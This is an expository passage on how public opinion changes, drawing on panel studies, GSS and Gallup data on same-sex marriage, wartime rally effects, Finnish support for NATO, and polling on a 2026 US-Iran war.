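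In a follow-up, Vaisey and Kiley tested the same 183 items with a stricter method. They analysed each panel separately, giving 536 combinations of item and panel, and compared how well models fitted all three answers instead of just the third. A settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71% of cases and an active-updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Among the items in all three panels, 69 favoured settled dispositions in every panel. Only three favoured updating in every panel, and they covered reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar rather than opinions.

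### What a four-year panel can miss

Each of these panels lasted about four years. At the median GSS rate, national opinion moves one point in that time, but a panel of 1,000 people cannot reliably detect a change of less than about three points. Vaisey and Kiley found that most items were compatible with no change in the national average over four years. One would expect this result for a typical attitude even if it were drifting steadily.

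Rare changes of mind can also add up. The 37 people who changed their minds on abortion were 1.6% of the sample over two years. If the same share changed their minds on a question and all moved in the same direction, national opinion would shift by 0.8 points per year, more than three times the median rate. The panel results rule out mass conversion on most subjects, but they don't show that generational replacement accounts for nearly all change in opinion. That also depends on how much the individual changes cancel out.

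Neither method can reliably count how many people are updating. As Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge, their test detects whether anybody is updating, and a large φ could come from a few people making big changes. Errors in recording or understanding answers look exactly like temporary changes, so they pull φ towards 0.5 and hide some real updating.

The 2020 method can entirely miss a change in opinion that everyone shares, because its equation absorbs the change into the constant, α. Marijuana is probably an example. Kiley and Vaisey concluded that recent change in opinion on legalisation came mainly from replacement. But support rose faster than replacement alone could explain, and *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2026) shows that it also rose among people whom the GSS interviewed repeatedly. In the follow-up, marijuana was among the questions with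 active updating in at least one panel.

Settled views can still change when circumstances do. Vaisey and Kiley write that lasting change among adults seems "confined to major public events", and their panels covered a financial crisis, a change of president and a national argument over gay rights. On subjects where no such event occurred, four years of data cannot show how opinion would respond to one. Nor can the data show the effect of any means of persuasion that did not exist between 2006 and 2014.

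### Longer panels and newer methods

Longer-running panels show more lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course*, a 2023 study by Lersch, used six long-running panels in five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits. People changed in lasting ways during adulthood, but these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. Answers also fluctuated a good deal from year to year.

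The disagreement with the GSS results is smaller than it looks. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues attribute it to a "tournament of models" in which researchers ask whether people change and neglect how much. Using 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, they found that change within individuals is common but generally small. In the United States, it was less common among college graduates than among everyone else.

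The same small average change can result from very different individual behaviour. Keskintürk and colleagues express the average change in a panel as the product of the share of people who change, the size of their changes and the balance of direction among them. The average rises by 0.1 if half the public moves 0.2 units in favour of a policy, or if a tenth moves a full unit, provided everyone else stays put.

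To see whether real data could distinguish such cases, they ran a million simulations of the GSS marijuana panels, varying all three quantities along with the reliability of the answers, and kept the 911 that came closest to the actual responses. The direction of change was fairly consistent across these simulations, with a median of 82% of changers moving towards legalisation, but the number of people who changed was not. Small shifts among a large part of the public fitted the data as well as complete reversals by a few people.

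Identifying the individuals who changed was harder still. Keskintürk and colleagues generated artificial panels in which they knew who had changed, then tried to pick those people out from their answers. In panels modelled on the GSS, they found 43% of the people who had changed on marijuana and 36% on abortion. In panels modelled on a study of immigration spending, with 17 interviews over 34 weeks, they found 61%.

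## Same-sex marriage: a rapid rise and a partial reversal

In 1988, 11.6% of Americans agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry. In 2016, 59.2% did, the largest change that Rosenfeld found on any attitude question in the General Social Survey. Polls cover nearly all of the change in opinion, from the years when hardly any national politician supported same-sex marriage, through the Supreme Court's nationwide legalisation in 2015, to a recent decline. Support rose by an average of under two points a year for about three decades, while better-funded organisations campaigned against it. Since 2023 it has fallen by six points, with no change in the law.

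### How fast support rose

The polling company Gallup asks whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid. Gallup (2026) recorded 27% support in March 1996 and 71% in May 2022, an average rise of 1.7 points per year, which is the same rate as in the GSS. The GSS question offers a neutral answer, which Rosenfeld counts as not supporting same-sex marriage, but the two surveys still recorded similar levels of support. In 2008 the GSS figure was 39% and Gallup's was 40%, and in 2016 they were 59% and 61%.

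| Survey and period | Start | End | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, 1988–2016 | 11.6% | 59.2% | +1.7 |
| GSS, 1988–2008 | 11.6% | 39% | +1.4 |
| GSS, 2008–2016 | 39% | 59.2% | +2.5 |
| Gallup, 1996–2022 | 27% | 71% | +1.7 |
| Gallup, 2004–2009 | 42% | 40% | −0.4 |
| Gallup, 2009–2015 | 40% | 60% | +3.3 |
| Gallup, 2022–2026 | 71% | 65% | −1.5 |

In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage was flat between 2004 and 2009, then climbed 20 points by 2015, the fastest sustained rise in the series. The 2009 reading may have been a little low and the 2015 reading a little high, but a line fitted through all ten readings from that period still gives a rise of 3.0 points per year. Measured support jumped from 44% in May 2010 to 53% in May 2011, but it was back at 48% by December 2011, so some of that jump was probably sampling error.

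The order of Gallup's questions made a large difference in the early years. In May 2004, when interviewers asked about gay rights first, 42% of people supported same-sex marriage. In four other polls between February and July that year, without those earlier questions, support was between 32% and 36%. Comparing the July 2004 figure of 32% with the May 2011 figure of 53% gives a rise of three points per year. Starting from the May 2004 poll, which used the same question order as the later ones, gives half that rate.

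All of these figures are American, and the pace varied widely even within the United States. *Policy Backlash* (Barclay and Flores, 2017) estimated support in each state for every year from 1992 by combining national polls with census data on the state's population. Support rose in every state between 1992 and 2014, by an average of 26 points. But 15 states, mostly in the South and the Great Plains, gained 20 points or less, which is under one point per year, while 18 gained 30 points or more. Since the pace varied this much among states that shared the same presidents, Supreme Court and national television, there is little reason to expect other countries to match the American average.

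### Who changed, and when

Kranjac and Wagmiller studied an older General Social Survey question, which asks whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. They used Firebaugh's regression method to estimate, for each of three periods, how much of the change came from people changing their minds and how much came from younger generations replacing older ones.

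| Period | Total change | Within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The last three totals follow from the percentage shares that Kranjac and Wagmiller report. Their text gives 37.0 points for the whole period, which appears to be a misprint because it matches neither those shares nor the change between the first and last surveys. The two parts do not add up exactly to the total because the method fits straight lines to a trend that was not straight.

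Cohort replacement raised acceptance throughout, by between a quarter and half a point per year. The national trend went from nearly flat to rising quickly mainly because people who were already adults changed direction. Before 1991 they were becoming less accepting, which cancelled out nearly all the effect of replacement. After 1991 they became more accepting, by 0.9 points per year at first and 1.3 after 2002.

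Over the whole period, between 52% and 62% of the change came from within cohorts, depending on the version of the model. On same-sex marriage itself, Rosenfeld cites Baunach's estimate that cohort replacement produced less than half of the change.

A panel survey provides a separate check because it follows the same people over time. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, followed 1,378 adults who answered the same question in November 2008, October 2014 and February 2016. People could support full marriage rights, civil unions only, or neither. Support for marriage rose by 13 points, or 1.8 points per year. In Gallup's polls and the GSS, which include new adults, it rose by about 20 points over nearly the same years. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that people changing their minds accounted for about two-thirds of the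 rise.

Lee and Mutz also found no difference in the speed of change by age, sex, race, income, education or region. Republicans moved towards support faster than Democrats, partly because Democrats were more supportive to begin with. The panel became slightly more conservative and more Republican over those years, so a general drift to the left cannot explain the rise in support.

### Knowing someone gay

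Personal contact is the best-tested explanation. Many gay people came out during the 1980s and 1990s, some of them because the AIDS epidemic forced them to organise. In *Newsweek* surveys, the share of Americans who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67.0% in 2008. Rosenfeld found that people who had one were more likely to support same-sex marriage, after allowing for age, party, region and education. In Rosenfeld's model, someone with a 35% chance of supporting it without a gay friend would have a 53% chance with one.

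These surveys sampled different people each time, so we cannot rule out that gay people came out mainly to friends who already supported them. Lee and Mutz compared each person's answers only with that person's own answers at other interviews, a method known as fixed effects, so stable traits such as upbringing could not produce the result. People who went from having no gay friend or relative to having one became over 20 points more likely to support same-sex marriage. People might also hear more from gay friends once they become more accepting, but contact still mattered in a second model that allowed for this.

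Even so, contact accounts for only a modest part of the national change. The share of the panel with a gay friend or relative rose from 64.0% to 71.3%. If each additional person with such a contact became 20 points more likely to support same-sex marriage, national support would rise by about 1.5 points, out of the 13 that Lee and Mutz observed. Similarly, the *Newsweek* figures show a 44-point rise in contact. If contact raised support by 18 points among the people affected, it would explain about eight points of the 27-point rise in the GSS between 1988 and 2008.

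These calculations may understate the role of contact. Asking only whether people have a gay friend or relative doesn't capture making a second gay friend or becoming close to an acquaintance. In the panel, 17% of people switched from no to yes, but the overall share answering yes rose by only seven points, so about one person in ten must have switched from yes to no. Few people lose every gay friend and relative, so some of these answers were unreliable. Random errors like these usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

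Lee and Mutz also found that people became more supportive if they stopped identifying as born-again Christians, went to church less often, or gained more education. Together with contact, these changes explain about 30% of the rise in the panel, and the rest came from something the survey did not measure.

Rosenfeld also compares the trends in contact and support. The share of Americans with a gay friend passed 50% in about 1995, and support for same-sex marriage reached the same level in about 2012. Rosenfeld suggests that contact may have influenced opinion slowly, over about 17 years. The match between the trends is weak evidence of such an influence, because any two trends that rise steadily for decades will line up at some delay.

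### Presidents and other leaders

Contact with gay people rose gradually, but moral judgements changed suddenly in the early 1990s. The share of GSS respondents who said gay sex was "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993, or 5.7 points per year. Answers to this type of question rarely change so fast. People who were then about 20, 40 and 60 years old all began to grow more accepting at the same time, which suggests an event that reached everyone.

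Rosenfeld points to Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign as a possible cause. Clinton promised to let gay people serve in the military and, in his televised speech accepting the Democratic nomination, named gay people among the groups that politicians had treated as outsiders. Until then, leading American politicians who mentioned gay people had nearly always done so with hostility, and most voters did not know anyone who was openly gay. Voters without personal experience of an issue are more likely to follow politicians' cues.

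The evidence for a Clinton effect rests almost entirely on timing, which is imprecise. The GSS did not ask the question in 1992, so the decline could have begun before the campaign or after the election. As president, Clinton departed from the campaign by signing the law that kept openly gay people out of the military and another that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, yet acceptance continued to rise. If the campaign did matter, it may have started a change that no longer depended on Clinton's support.

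Lee and Mutz looked for similar effects from later leaders. If Barack Obama's endorsement of same-sex marriage had changed minds, opinion should have shifted more among Democrats and African Americans than among other people. If Pope Francis's softer tone had changed minds, opinion should have shifted more among Catholics. Lee and Mutz found not even marginal support for either prediction. The test could not detect a leader's influence if it was equal across all groups, because their model counts any change shared by everyone as an effect of time.

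### Television and the argument from rights

Television is a popular explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention gay characters on the comedies *Roseanne* and *Friends*, and the comedian Ellen DeGeneres, who came out in 1997, four years after the fall in "always wrong" answers. Her announcement therefore cannot have started the change, though television may have helped to keep it going. Neither Kranjac and Wagmiller's study nor Lee and Mutz's measured what people watched.

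Kranjac and Wagmiller also suggest that the debate shifted from religion and morality to civil rights. In their view, people could still think gay sex was sinful but decide that the law should treat couples equally. But support for legal marriage did not pull ahead of moral acceptance, as it would have if many people had made that separation. In Gallup's polls, the share who called gay relations morally acceptable equaled the share who wanted same-sex marriage to be valid in 2004 (42%), 2018 (67%) and 2022 (71%), and moral acceptance was usually ahead in between. In the 2006 GSS, only 13% of people who said gay sex was "always wrong" supported same-sex marriage, compared with 84% of those who said it was "not wrong at all".

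So most of the new supporters seem to have changed their moral judgement as well as their view of the law. Arguments may still have helped to change that judgement. In Massachusetts, campaigners introduced state legislators to married same-sex couples from their own districts and talked about love and commitment. Some legislators had never spoken with an openly gay person before. Because the campaigners combined argument with personal contact, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

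### Courts, legislatures and backlash

Many scholars expected that judges who moved ahead of public opinion on same-sex marriage would provoke a backlash and set the cause back, and some warned activists to avoid the courts. Barclay and Flores tested this with their state estimates, comparing each state with itself over time. Support was 1.9 points lower than the model otherwise predicted in the year when a state's highest court ruled in favour of marriage or civil unions. It was 5.1 points higher in the year when a legislature passed such a law, and 3.4 points lower in the year when voters banned same-sex marriage in the state constitution.

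The dip after court rulings is barely distinguishable from zero, with a standard error of 0.97. Each further year of legal same-sex marriage was associated with another 1.2 points of support, enough to make up the loss in less than two years. The 1.2-point figure is probably too high, because the model has no separate term for each year, so the estimate may include some of the national rise. The estimated effect of legislative action may also be too high, since politicians tend to act when support is already growing.

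Legalising same-sex marriage did not stop the rise in support for it, but panel studies disagree on whether it also made attitudes more favourable. Flores and Barclay's *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization* used interviews with the same people before and after the Supreme Court's 2013 decisions on same-sex marriage, and compared states that introduced same-sex marriage at about that time with states that did not. Anti-gay attitudes fell most in the states that introduced it. The Williams Institute's summary of the study, *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016), reports no large or lasting negative reaction. Lee and Mutz, however, found no extra change in states that had recently legalised same-sex marriage. The two results could both be right, because Lee and Mutz's interviews were years apart and measured support for same-sex marriage rather than feelings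 about gay people.

Popular votes may have done more harm than court rulings. *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* (Donovan and Tolbert, 2013) also used panel data and found that religious people felt less warmly towards gay people after a vote on marriage in their state. This fits the lower support that Barclay and Flores found in years when voters passed a ban.

The clearest sign of a national backlash came in 2003. In Gallup polls that didn't ask other gay rights questions first, support for same-sex marriage fell from 39% in late June, just after the Supreme Court struck down laws against gay sex, to 31% in mid-December, a month after Massachusetts's highest court ruled for same-sex marriage. Support returned to 39% by the spring of 2005. No similar drop followed the 2015 ruling that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. Gallup found 60% support the month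 before the ruling, 58% the month after and 61% a year later. Among Republicans, support rose from 30% just after the ruling to 40% a year later, according to the encyclopedia article *Public opinion of same-sex marriage in the United States*, but each figure comes from only a few hundred interviews.

### Better-funded opponents

Support for same-sex marriage rose even though its opponents had more money, so money did not determine the direction of public opinion. Rosenfeld compared the annual revenue of the largest national organisations on each side. Groups opposed to gay rights took in more than ten times as much as gay-rights groups in the early 1990s, and still about three times as much in 2010. The Christian organisation Focus on the Family, one of the opponents, averaged over $150 million a year between 1990 and 2010, in 2015 dollars. The five largest gay-rights groups together did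 not reach $50 million a year until 2008. These totals leave out the Catholic Church and the Republican Party, which also opposed same-sex marriage.

Revenue is a crude measure of persuasion, because Focus on the Family worked on other issues too. But the opponents' advantage also showed in elections, where supporters of same-sex marriage had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row by 2008. National opinion continued to move towards supporters anyway, and in 2012 they won votes in Maine, Maryland, Minnesota and Washington. The opposition did not prevent a 47-point gain in support. It may have slowed the rise, but nobody can observe how fast support would have grown without it.

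### The decline since 2022

Support in Gallup's polls was 71% in both 2022 and 2023, then fell to 69%, 68% and, in May 2026, 65%. Gallup gives each poll a margin of error of four points, including the design effect, so a difference between two polls has to exceed about five points to be statistically significant. The six-point fall since 2023 is barely significant, but three declines in a row make chance a less likely explanation.

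The change among Republicans is much larger. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), their support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, or 4.5 points per year. This was faster than the rise between 2016 and 2021, which averaged three points per year. Even if each poll reached only 300 Republicans, an 18-point fall would be well beyond sampling error. Support among Democrats was 87% in both 2022 and 2026.

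If Republicans are about 28% of adults, the fall in their support alone lowered the national figure by five points. Support among independents is 67%, six points below its 2022 level, but the drop is recent. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) put it at 76% a year earlier, one point below its record. One more poll may show whether the drop was real.

Gallup interviews different people each year, so some of the Republican decline may reflect changes in who identifies as a Republican. If supporters of same-sex marriage left the party, or opponents joined it, Republican support would fall even if nobody changed their mind about marriage. Party switching cannot lower the national figure, though, and generational replacement is still raising it. In 2026, 78% of adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. With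 2% of adults replaced each year, that 26-point gap adds about half a point a year to national support. Support among people who were already adults in 2022 has therefore probably fallen by about eight points, compared with six among all adults.

Contact alone does not easily explain the reversal. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that the country had more than 800,000 married same-sex couples by 2025, so Americans are unlikely to know fewer gay people than they did in 2022. Politics changed more. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes. Lawmakers in at least 11 states have recently introduced measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage, and the Southern Baptist Convention has called for the reversal of the 2015 ruling. The share of Republicans who consider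 changing one's gender morally acceptable also fell, from 22% in 2021 to 5% in 2026. This pattern could mean that Republicans were taking cues from their leaders or that the leaders were following their voters.

The latest drop was concentrated among older people. Support among those aged 55 and over fell eight points, from the 60% reported in Gallup (2025) to 52% in 2026, while support among younger adults hardly changed. In 2024, Gallup expected growth to resume in the coming decades, provided that younger generations remained more supportive. At half a point per year, generational replacement would restore the six points lost since 2023 in about 12 years, but only if adults of all ages stopped turning against same-sex marriage.

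## Wartime enemies and sudden threats

Finnish support for joining NATO, the Western military alliance, rose by 34 percentage points in about six months. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States took about 20 years to rise as much. The Finnish figures come from *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns* (2022) by EVA, a Finnish think tank that has asked about NATO every year since 1998. In the second and third weeks of the war in Ukraine, 60% of Finns were in favour of joining, up from 26% the previous autumn.

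Wars and foreign threats produce some of the fastest changes of opinion on record. Some reverse within a few years and others last much longer. Opinion on a long war can also change gradually. Smith gives two reasons why survey answers about national security change so easily. Conditions abroad can change enormously in a few days, and most people have no direct experience of them, as they do of crime or inflation, so they depend on what leaders and the media tell them. Researchers disagree about which reason matters more.

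### Rallies that fade

Political scientists call a short, sharp rise in approval of a country's leaders during a crisis a rally-round-the-flag effect. John Mueller popularised the idea in the early 1970s. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) gives three well-known American examples.

| Crisis | President | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, 1979 | Jimmy Carter | 26 points |
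| Victory in the Gulf War, 1991 | George H. W. Bush | 30 points |
| Attacks of September 2001 | George W. Bush | 39 points, to 90% |

Before the September 2001 attacks, 49% of Americans did not approve of the president. About four in five of them must have switched to approving afterward.

Rallies can extend well beyond support for the president. In the GSS of February and March 1991, during and just after the Gulf War, confidence in the military rose by 27.1 points and liking for Israel by 22.8. Smaller rises included 12.5 points in liking for Egypt, which had joined the coalition against Iraq, and 14.1 points in confidence in organised religion, which had no obvious connection with the war.

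These annual figures probably understate how fast opinion changed. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, about seven months before the 1991 survey. If the whole rise in confidence in the military came after the invasion, the rate was about 46 points per year.

The boost to the two Bushes did not last until they stood for re-election. Gelpi, Reifler and Feaver (2007), in *Iraq the Vote*, note that both presidents had great public support after launching a war in Iraq but were soon level in the polls with Democratic challengers. The elder Bush lost the election of November 1992, 20 months after the Gulf War ended. The younger Bush was level with his opponent three years after the September 2001 attacks. Voting intentions differ from approval ratings, but a president with 90% approval would not be in a close race. If the younger Bush's whole 39-point rise had gone in those three years, his approval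 had fallen by an average of at least 13 points per year.

Gelpi and colleagues attribute the challengers' strength partly to worries about the economy and health care costs. A rally can therefore fade without anyone changing their mind about the crisis, because voters go back to judging the president on other issues.

Support for a war itself also tends to fall. Hogenboom-Jones's *Approval of Iran War in Historical Context* reviews Gallup's questions about American military action since the 1980s. Approval of the Iraq War fell from 76% when it began in 2003 to 60% nine months later, a rate of 21 points per year. Approval also fell by 18 points for the military presence in Haiti in 1994 and by eight points for the action against Libya in 2011.

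The clearest record of a complete rise and fall is in support for more defence spending, which rose by 31 points from 1978 to 1980 and was back at about its 1978 level by 1982. Smith suggests that support fell because the crises in Afghanistan and Iran had ended or faded and the country was better prepared militarily. If so, people may have wanted the same level of defence throughout, and stopped asking for more once they thought they had it.

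Wars have also temporarily improved the reputation of the United Nations. Approval of its work peaked in 1953–54, around the end of the Korean War, and again in 1991. Four other series of questions about the UN followed a similar pattern.

A rally can still have lasting effects through the laws governments pass during it. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and the act was still in force ten years later, long after Bush's extra support had gone.

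### Finland and Sweden after February 2022

Finnish opinion on NATO membership had been stable for decades. In an older survey cited by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, 52% of Finns opposed joining. The pollster's research director said opinion had hardly changed since the early 1990s. In autumn 2021, EVA found that support had risen four points in a year, which it treated as a clear change because the figures usually moved so little. At that point, 40% of Finns opposed membership and a third were undecided.

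Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. A different pollster had put support at 28% in January, so almost all of the increase probably came in the weeks around the invasion.

| Date of survey | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | 26% | 40% |
| 4–15 March 2022 | 60% | 19% |
| November 2022 (published) | 78% | 8% |
| Autumn 2024 | 71% | not given |
| 12–24 March 2025 | 66% | 11% |

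The November 2022 figures come from RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, and the 2025 ones from EVA's *Alliance Under Scrutiny* (2025). The 2024 figure follows from EVA's statement that support fell by five points in the six months to March 2025. The answers are not perfectly comparable, because the surveys from before Finland applied measured support for joining, while the later ones asked whether people's attitude to membership was favourable, neutral or unfavourable. In 2025, 20% chose neutral. The change of question could account for a few points, but hardly for a rise of 52 points.

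Support has fallen slowly since 2022. It dropped by 12 points in the 28 months to March 2025, or about five points per year, which left about three-quarters of the rise in place. A separate University of Helsinki project found the same rate. In its 2024 *Survey*, 83% of Finns said they would vote for membership. By April 2026, support was 73%, according to *Finns expect decision-makers to clear tensions in the international system*. At five points per year, opinion would take about ten years to return to its level before the invasion.

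This case differs from an ordinary rally in two ways. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine, so the reason for the change remained. Finland also joined NATO in April 2023, which made membership the status quo rather than a proposal. The polls cannot show how much each contributed.

Finns kept supporting NATO membership even as they lost confidence in their allies. By March 2025, 53% believed that membership did not guarantee help in a real crisis. Confidence in that help had fallen 17 points since autumn 2023, or about 12 points per year, more than twice as fast as support for membership. In 2026, only about a tenth of Finns thought the current American administration would be willing to defend its NATO allies. The University of Helsinki links the decline in support to uncertainty about the United States, but most Finns evidently still preferred membership to facing Russia without it.

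Generational replacement explains very little of the decline. In EVA's 2025 survey, 61% of people aged 18 to 25 viewed membership favourably, compared with 74% of those over 65. At 2% turnover a year, that gap would lower national support by about a quarter of a point annually. About 95% of the decline must have come from people who were already adults changing their minds.

Statista, a data company, puts support for seeking NATO membership shortly before the invasion at 37% in Sweden and 24% in Finland, and describes the shift that followed in both countries as drastic. Sweden applied at the same time as Finland and joined in March 2024.

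### Does hostility grow faster than it fades?

The GSS also recorded large changes in how Americans felt about rival powers and how likely they thought another war was. Dislike of China rose by 15.1 points between the 1989 and 1990 surveys, after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Americans had come to like Russia more after Mikhail Gorbachev took power and held a successful summit with Ronald Reagan. The table shows the largest changes for the worse alongside similar changes for the better.

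| Rising hostility or fear | Points per year | Falling hostility or fear | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of China, 1989–90 | 15.1 | Liking for Russia, 1985–86 | 11.8 |
| Expecting a world war, 1990–91 | 19.2 | No longer expecting a war, 1975–76 | 11.4 |
| Support for more defence spending, 1978–80 | 15.5 | Return to the earlier level, 1980–82 | 14.7 |

Opinion changed faster for the worse than for the better in all three rows, but this is weak evidence of a general rule. The first row compares two countries, and the second compares two questions about war. Only the third tracks answers to the same question as they rose and fell, and the two speeds were almost equal.

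All of these figures also come from Smith's list of the largest short-term changes, which leaves out slower ones. If Americans had taken ten years to forgive China for Tiananmen Square, the list would include the rise in dislike but not the recovery. Feelings sometimes improve very quickly, as they did towards Russia, but the list cannot show how quickly they usually improve.

Finnish support for joining NATO rose much faster than it fell, gaining 34 points in about six months and later losing five points per year. It reflects how people respond to a threat rather than how much they dislike Russia, but so does American support for defence spending, which fell as fast as it had risen. The two cases differ in what happened to the threat, since Iran released the American hostages in January 1981, while Russia's war in Ukraine continued.

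Bad news about a foreign country also tends to be more sudden than good news. An army can invade in a day, but trust usually takes years without incident to build. So even if people responded equally strongly to both, hostility would usually grow faster than it faded. The exceptions also involved sudden events. Liking for Russia rose quickly after a change of leadership, and liking for Israel rose 22.8 points during the Gulf War, more than any increase in hostility in the table.

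### Vietnam

American opinion on Vietnam moved about as far as Finnish opinion on NATO, but took eight years. The share of Americans who thought their country should have stayed out rose from 22.5% in 1964 to 56.9% in 1972, an average of 4.3 points per year. This was more than twice as fast as the change on same-sex marriage, but far slower than the rallies.

Mueller argues that opinion turns this slowly because the public reacts to the total number of dead. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Opinion*, a set of lecture slides, his argument is that the public will not tolerate a war with heavy casualties. A later version also considers what people think the war will achieve. The argument fits both the speed and the direction of the change in opinion on Vietnam. The total number of dead can only rise, so support for the war should keep falling, whereas it might recover after a single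 shock.

But American politicians also became more divided over the war as the number of dead rose, so the trend could reflect their disagreement. Two readings eight years apart cannot separate the two explanations or show whether most of the change came in one burst.

### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the public did not rally behind the attack. In Ramsay and Gallagher's review of the national polls from the first two months, support was 50% in the most favourable poll, by Fox News, and between 40% and 44% in the other early ones. After the first week, nearly all the figures were in the thirties.

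Ramsay and Gallagher conclude that there was no rally effect "that reached majority levels". This is an odd standard, because support can rise without reaching 50%. Comparisons from before and after the attack are a better test, and they also suggest there was no rally. PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (2026) reports 44% support at the end of the first week, roughly the same as in January, when the question was still hypothetical. Yokley's *Iran Strike Poll* found no change in approval of President Donald Trump after the strikes. In the New York Times average, Trump's approval was 41% just before the attack and 39% on 7 April, when the two sides agreed to a ceasefire.

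Ramsay and Gallagher also looked for a hidden rally in answers to more specific questions. In the most favourable result, 48% of registered voters thought the killing of Iran's leaders was justified, while 43% did not. Many other answers were negative from the start. In the second week, 62% of registered voters said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons, and 59% said Iran had not posed an imminent military threat. *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (Daniller, 2026) reports that by 22 March, 61% disapproved of Trump's handling of the conflict.

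Most people were sceptical of the war from its first days. In a CNN poll that ended on 1 March, 56% expected a long conflict and only 27% thought the United States had tried hard enough at diplomacy. Journalists often blamed the war's unpopularity on petrol prices, which rose after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. Higher prices probably reduced support, but they cannot explain the early scepticism.

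Support then declined at about the same speed as it had for the Iraq War, but from a much lower starting point. In Quinnipiac University polls, it fell from 40% in early March to 30% in late July, or about two points per month, compared with 1.8 for the Iraq War. Other pollsters found a slower decline. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, approval of the strikes was 38% in mid-March, and The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* gives about 33% for late July. Most Americans still disapproved of Trump's handling of Iran in late September, according to YouGov's *Deal or annihilation?* (2026).

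Opposition to sending ground troops seems to have grown much faster, from 60% in a CNN poll at the start of the war to 78% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll four weeks later. However, Ramsay and Gallagher warn that the pollsters' methods could account for some or all of the difference.

### Events or leaders?

Mueller's argument assumes that the public judges a war by its results. The political scientist Adam Berinsky disagrees. In a 2007 article on the Second World War and the Iraq War, summarised by the political science site Good Authority, he found "little evidence that citizens make complex cost/benefit calculations". Support held up when leading politicians agreed about a war and fell when they did not.

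The two arguments lead to different predictions about who will turn against a war. If people respond to casualties, those who follow the news most closely should react most strongly, whichever party they support. John Zaller, whose account of public opinion Berinsky builds on, predicted that when leaders agree, well-informed people should be the most supportive of a war, because they have heard the shared message most often. When leaders disagree, they should divide along party lines, each following their own side. The MIT slides cite a January 1941 poll on whether it was more important to help England as evidence that Americans were then hearing two competing messages.

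Casualties alone do not easily explain American support for the Second World War in its later years. Germany's surprise offensive in December 1944 led to the Battle of the Bulge, one of the bloodiest that American troops fought. Yet Princeton University polls showed no dip in support for the war at that time, according to the polling blog Mystery Pollster. American leaders were united, which fits Berinsky's argument. But the Allies were also winning, and most Americans valued the cause highly, so a public that weighed losses against benefits might also have kept supporting the war.

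MIT Political Science's *Research from Prof. Adam Berinsky's 2009 book In the Time of War* quotes Berinsky's view that major attacks on the country, such as Pearl Harbor and September 2001, affected support for war, but that support mostly followed domestic political conflict. The effects of events and politics are hard to separate in these cases because an attack of that size also makes leaders agree with one another. A poll taken afterwards measures the combined effect of the attack and that agreement.

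The main objection to Berinsky's theory comes from the Iraq War. Few leading American politicians spoke against the war beforehand, so according to the theory ordinary Democrats should have supported it, yet many did not. Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino argued that these Democrats were following foreign leaders, whose opposition the American media reported widely. A writer for Good Authority considers this a detail of the Iraq case and thinks Berinsky's main point still holds. But some prominent person, somewhere in the world, opposes almost every war. If a cue can come from any of these people, it is hard to imagine a result that would prove the theory wrong.

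The 1991 Gulf War raises a similar problem. The Senate authorised it by only 52 votes to 47, with most Democrats against, but the public still rallied. Berinsky's supporters could answer that most of the critics fell silent once the fighting began, and that the quick victory left them little to criticise.

The Iran war fits Berinsky's argument in one respect. In June 2026, 79% of Republicans approved of the military action, compared with 8% of Democrats. That gap is hard to explain if everyone was judging the war by the same casualties and petrol prices. But Ramsay and Gallagher observe that leading Democrats said little about Iran beyond demanding a vote in Congress. Democratic voters may not have needed to hear more, since those who distrusted Trump could have opposed the war simply because he started it.

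The best evidence that events can move opinion without leaders comes from Finland. In March 2022, two months before the government applied to join NATO, EVA asked Finns whether they would support membership even if the country's leaders did not, and 48% said they would. That was 22 points above total support the previous autumn, so about two-thirds of the 34-point rise did not depend on the leaders' approval, if respondents judged themselves correctly. They may not have, because it is easy to tell a pollster that you would disagree with your leaders. Their answers were never tested, since the leaders came out in favour.

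Later Finnish polls also differ from the American polls on Iran. In EVA's 2025 survey, more than half of supporters of every party viewed NATO membership favourably, from 51% in the Left Alliance to 91% in the National Coalition Party. Russia's invasion of neighbouring Ukraine apparently persuaded people across the political spectrum, and most of their parties then agreed with them.

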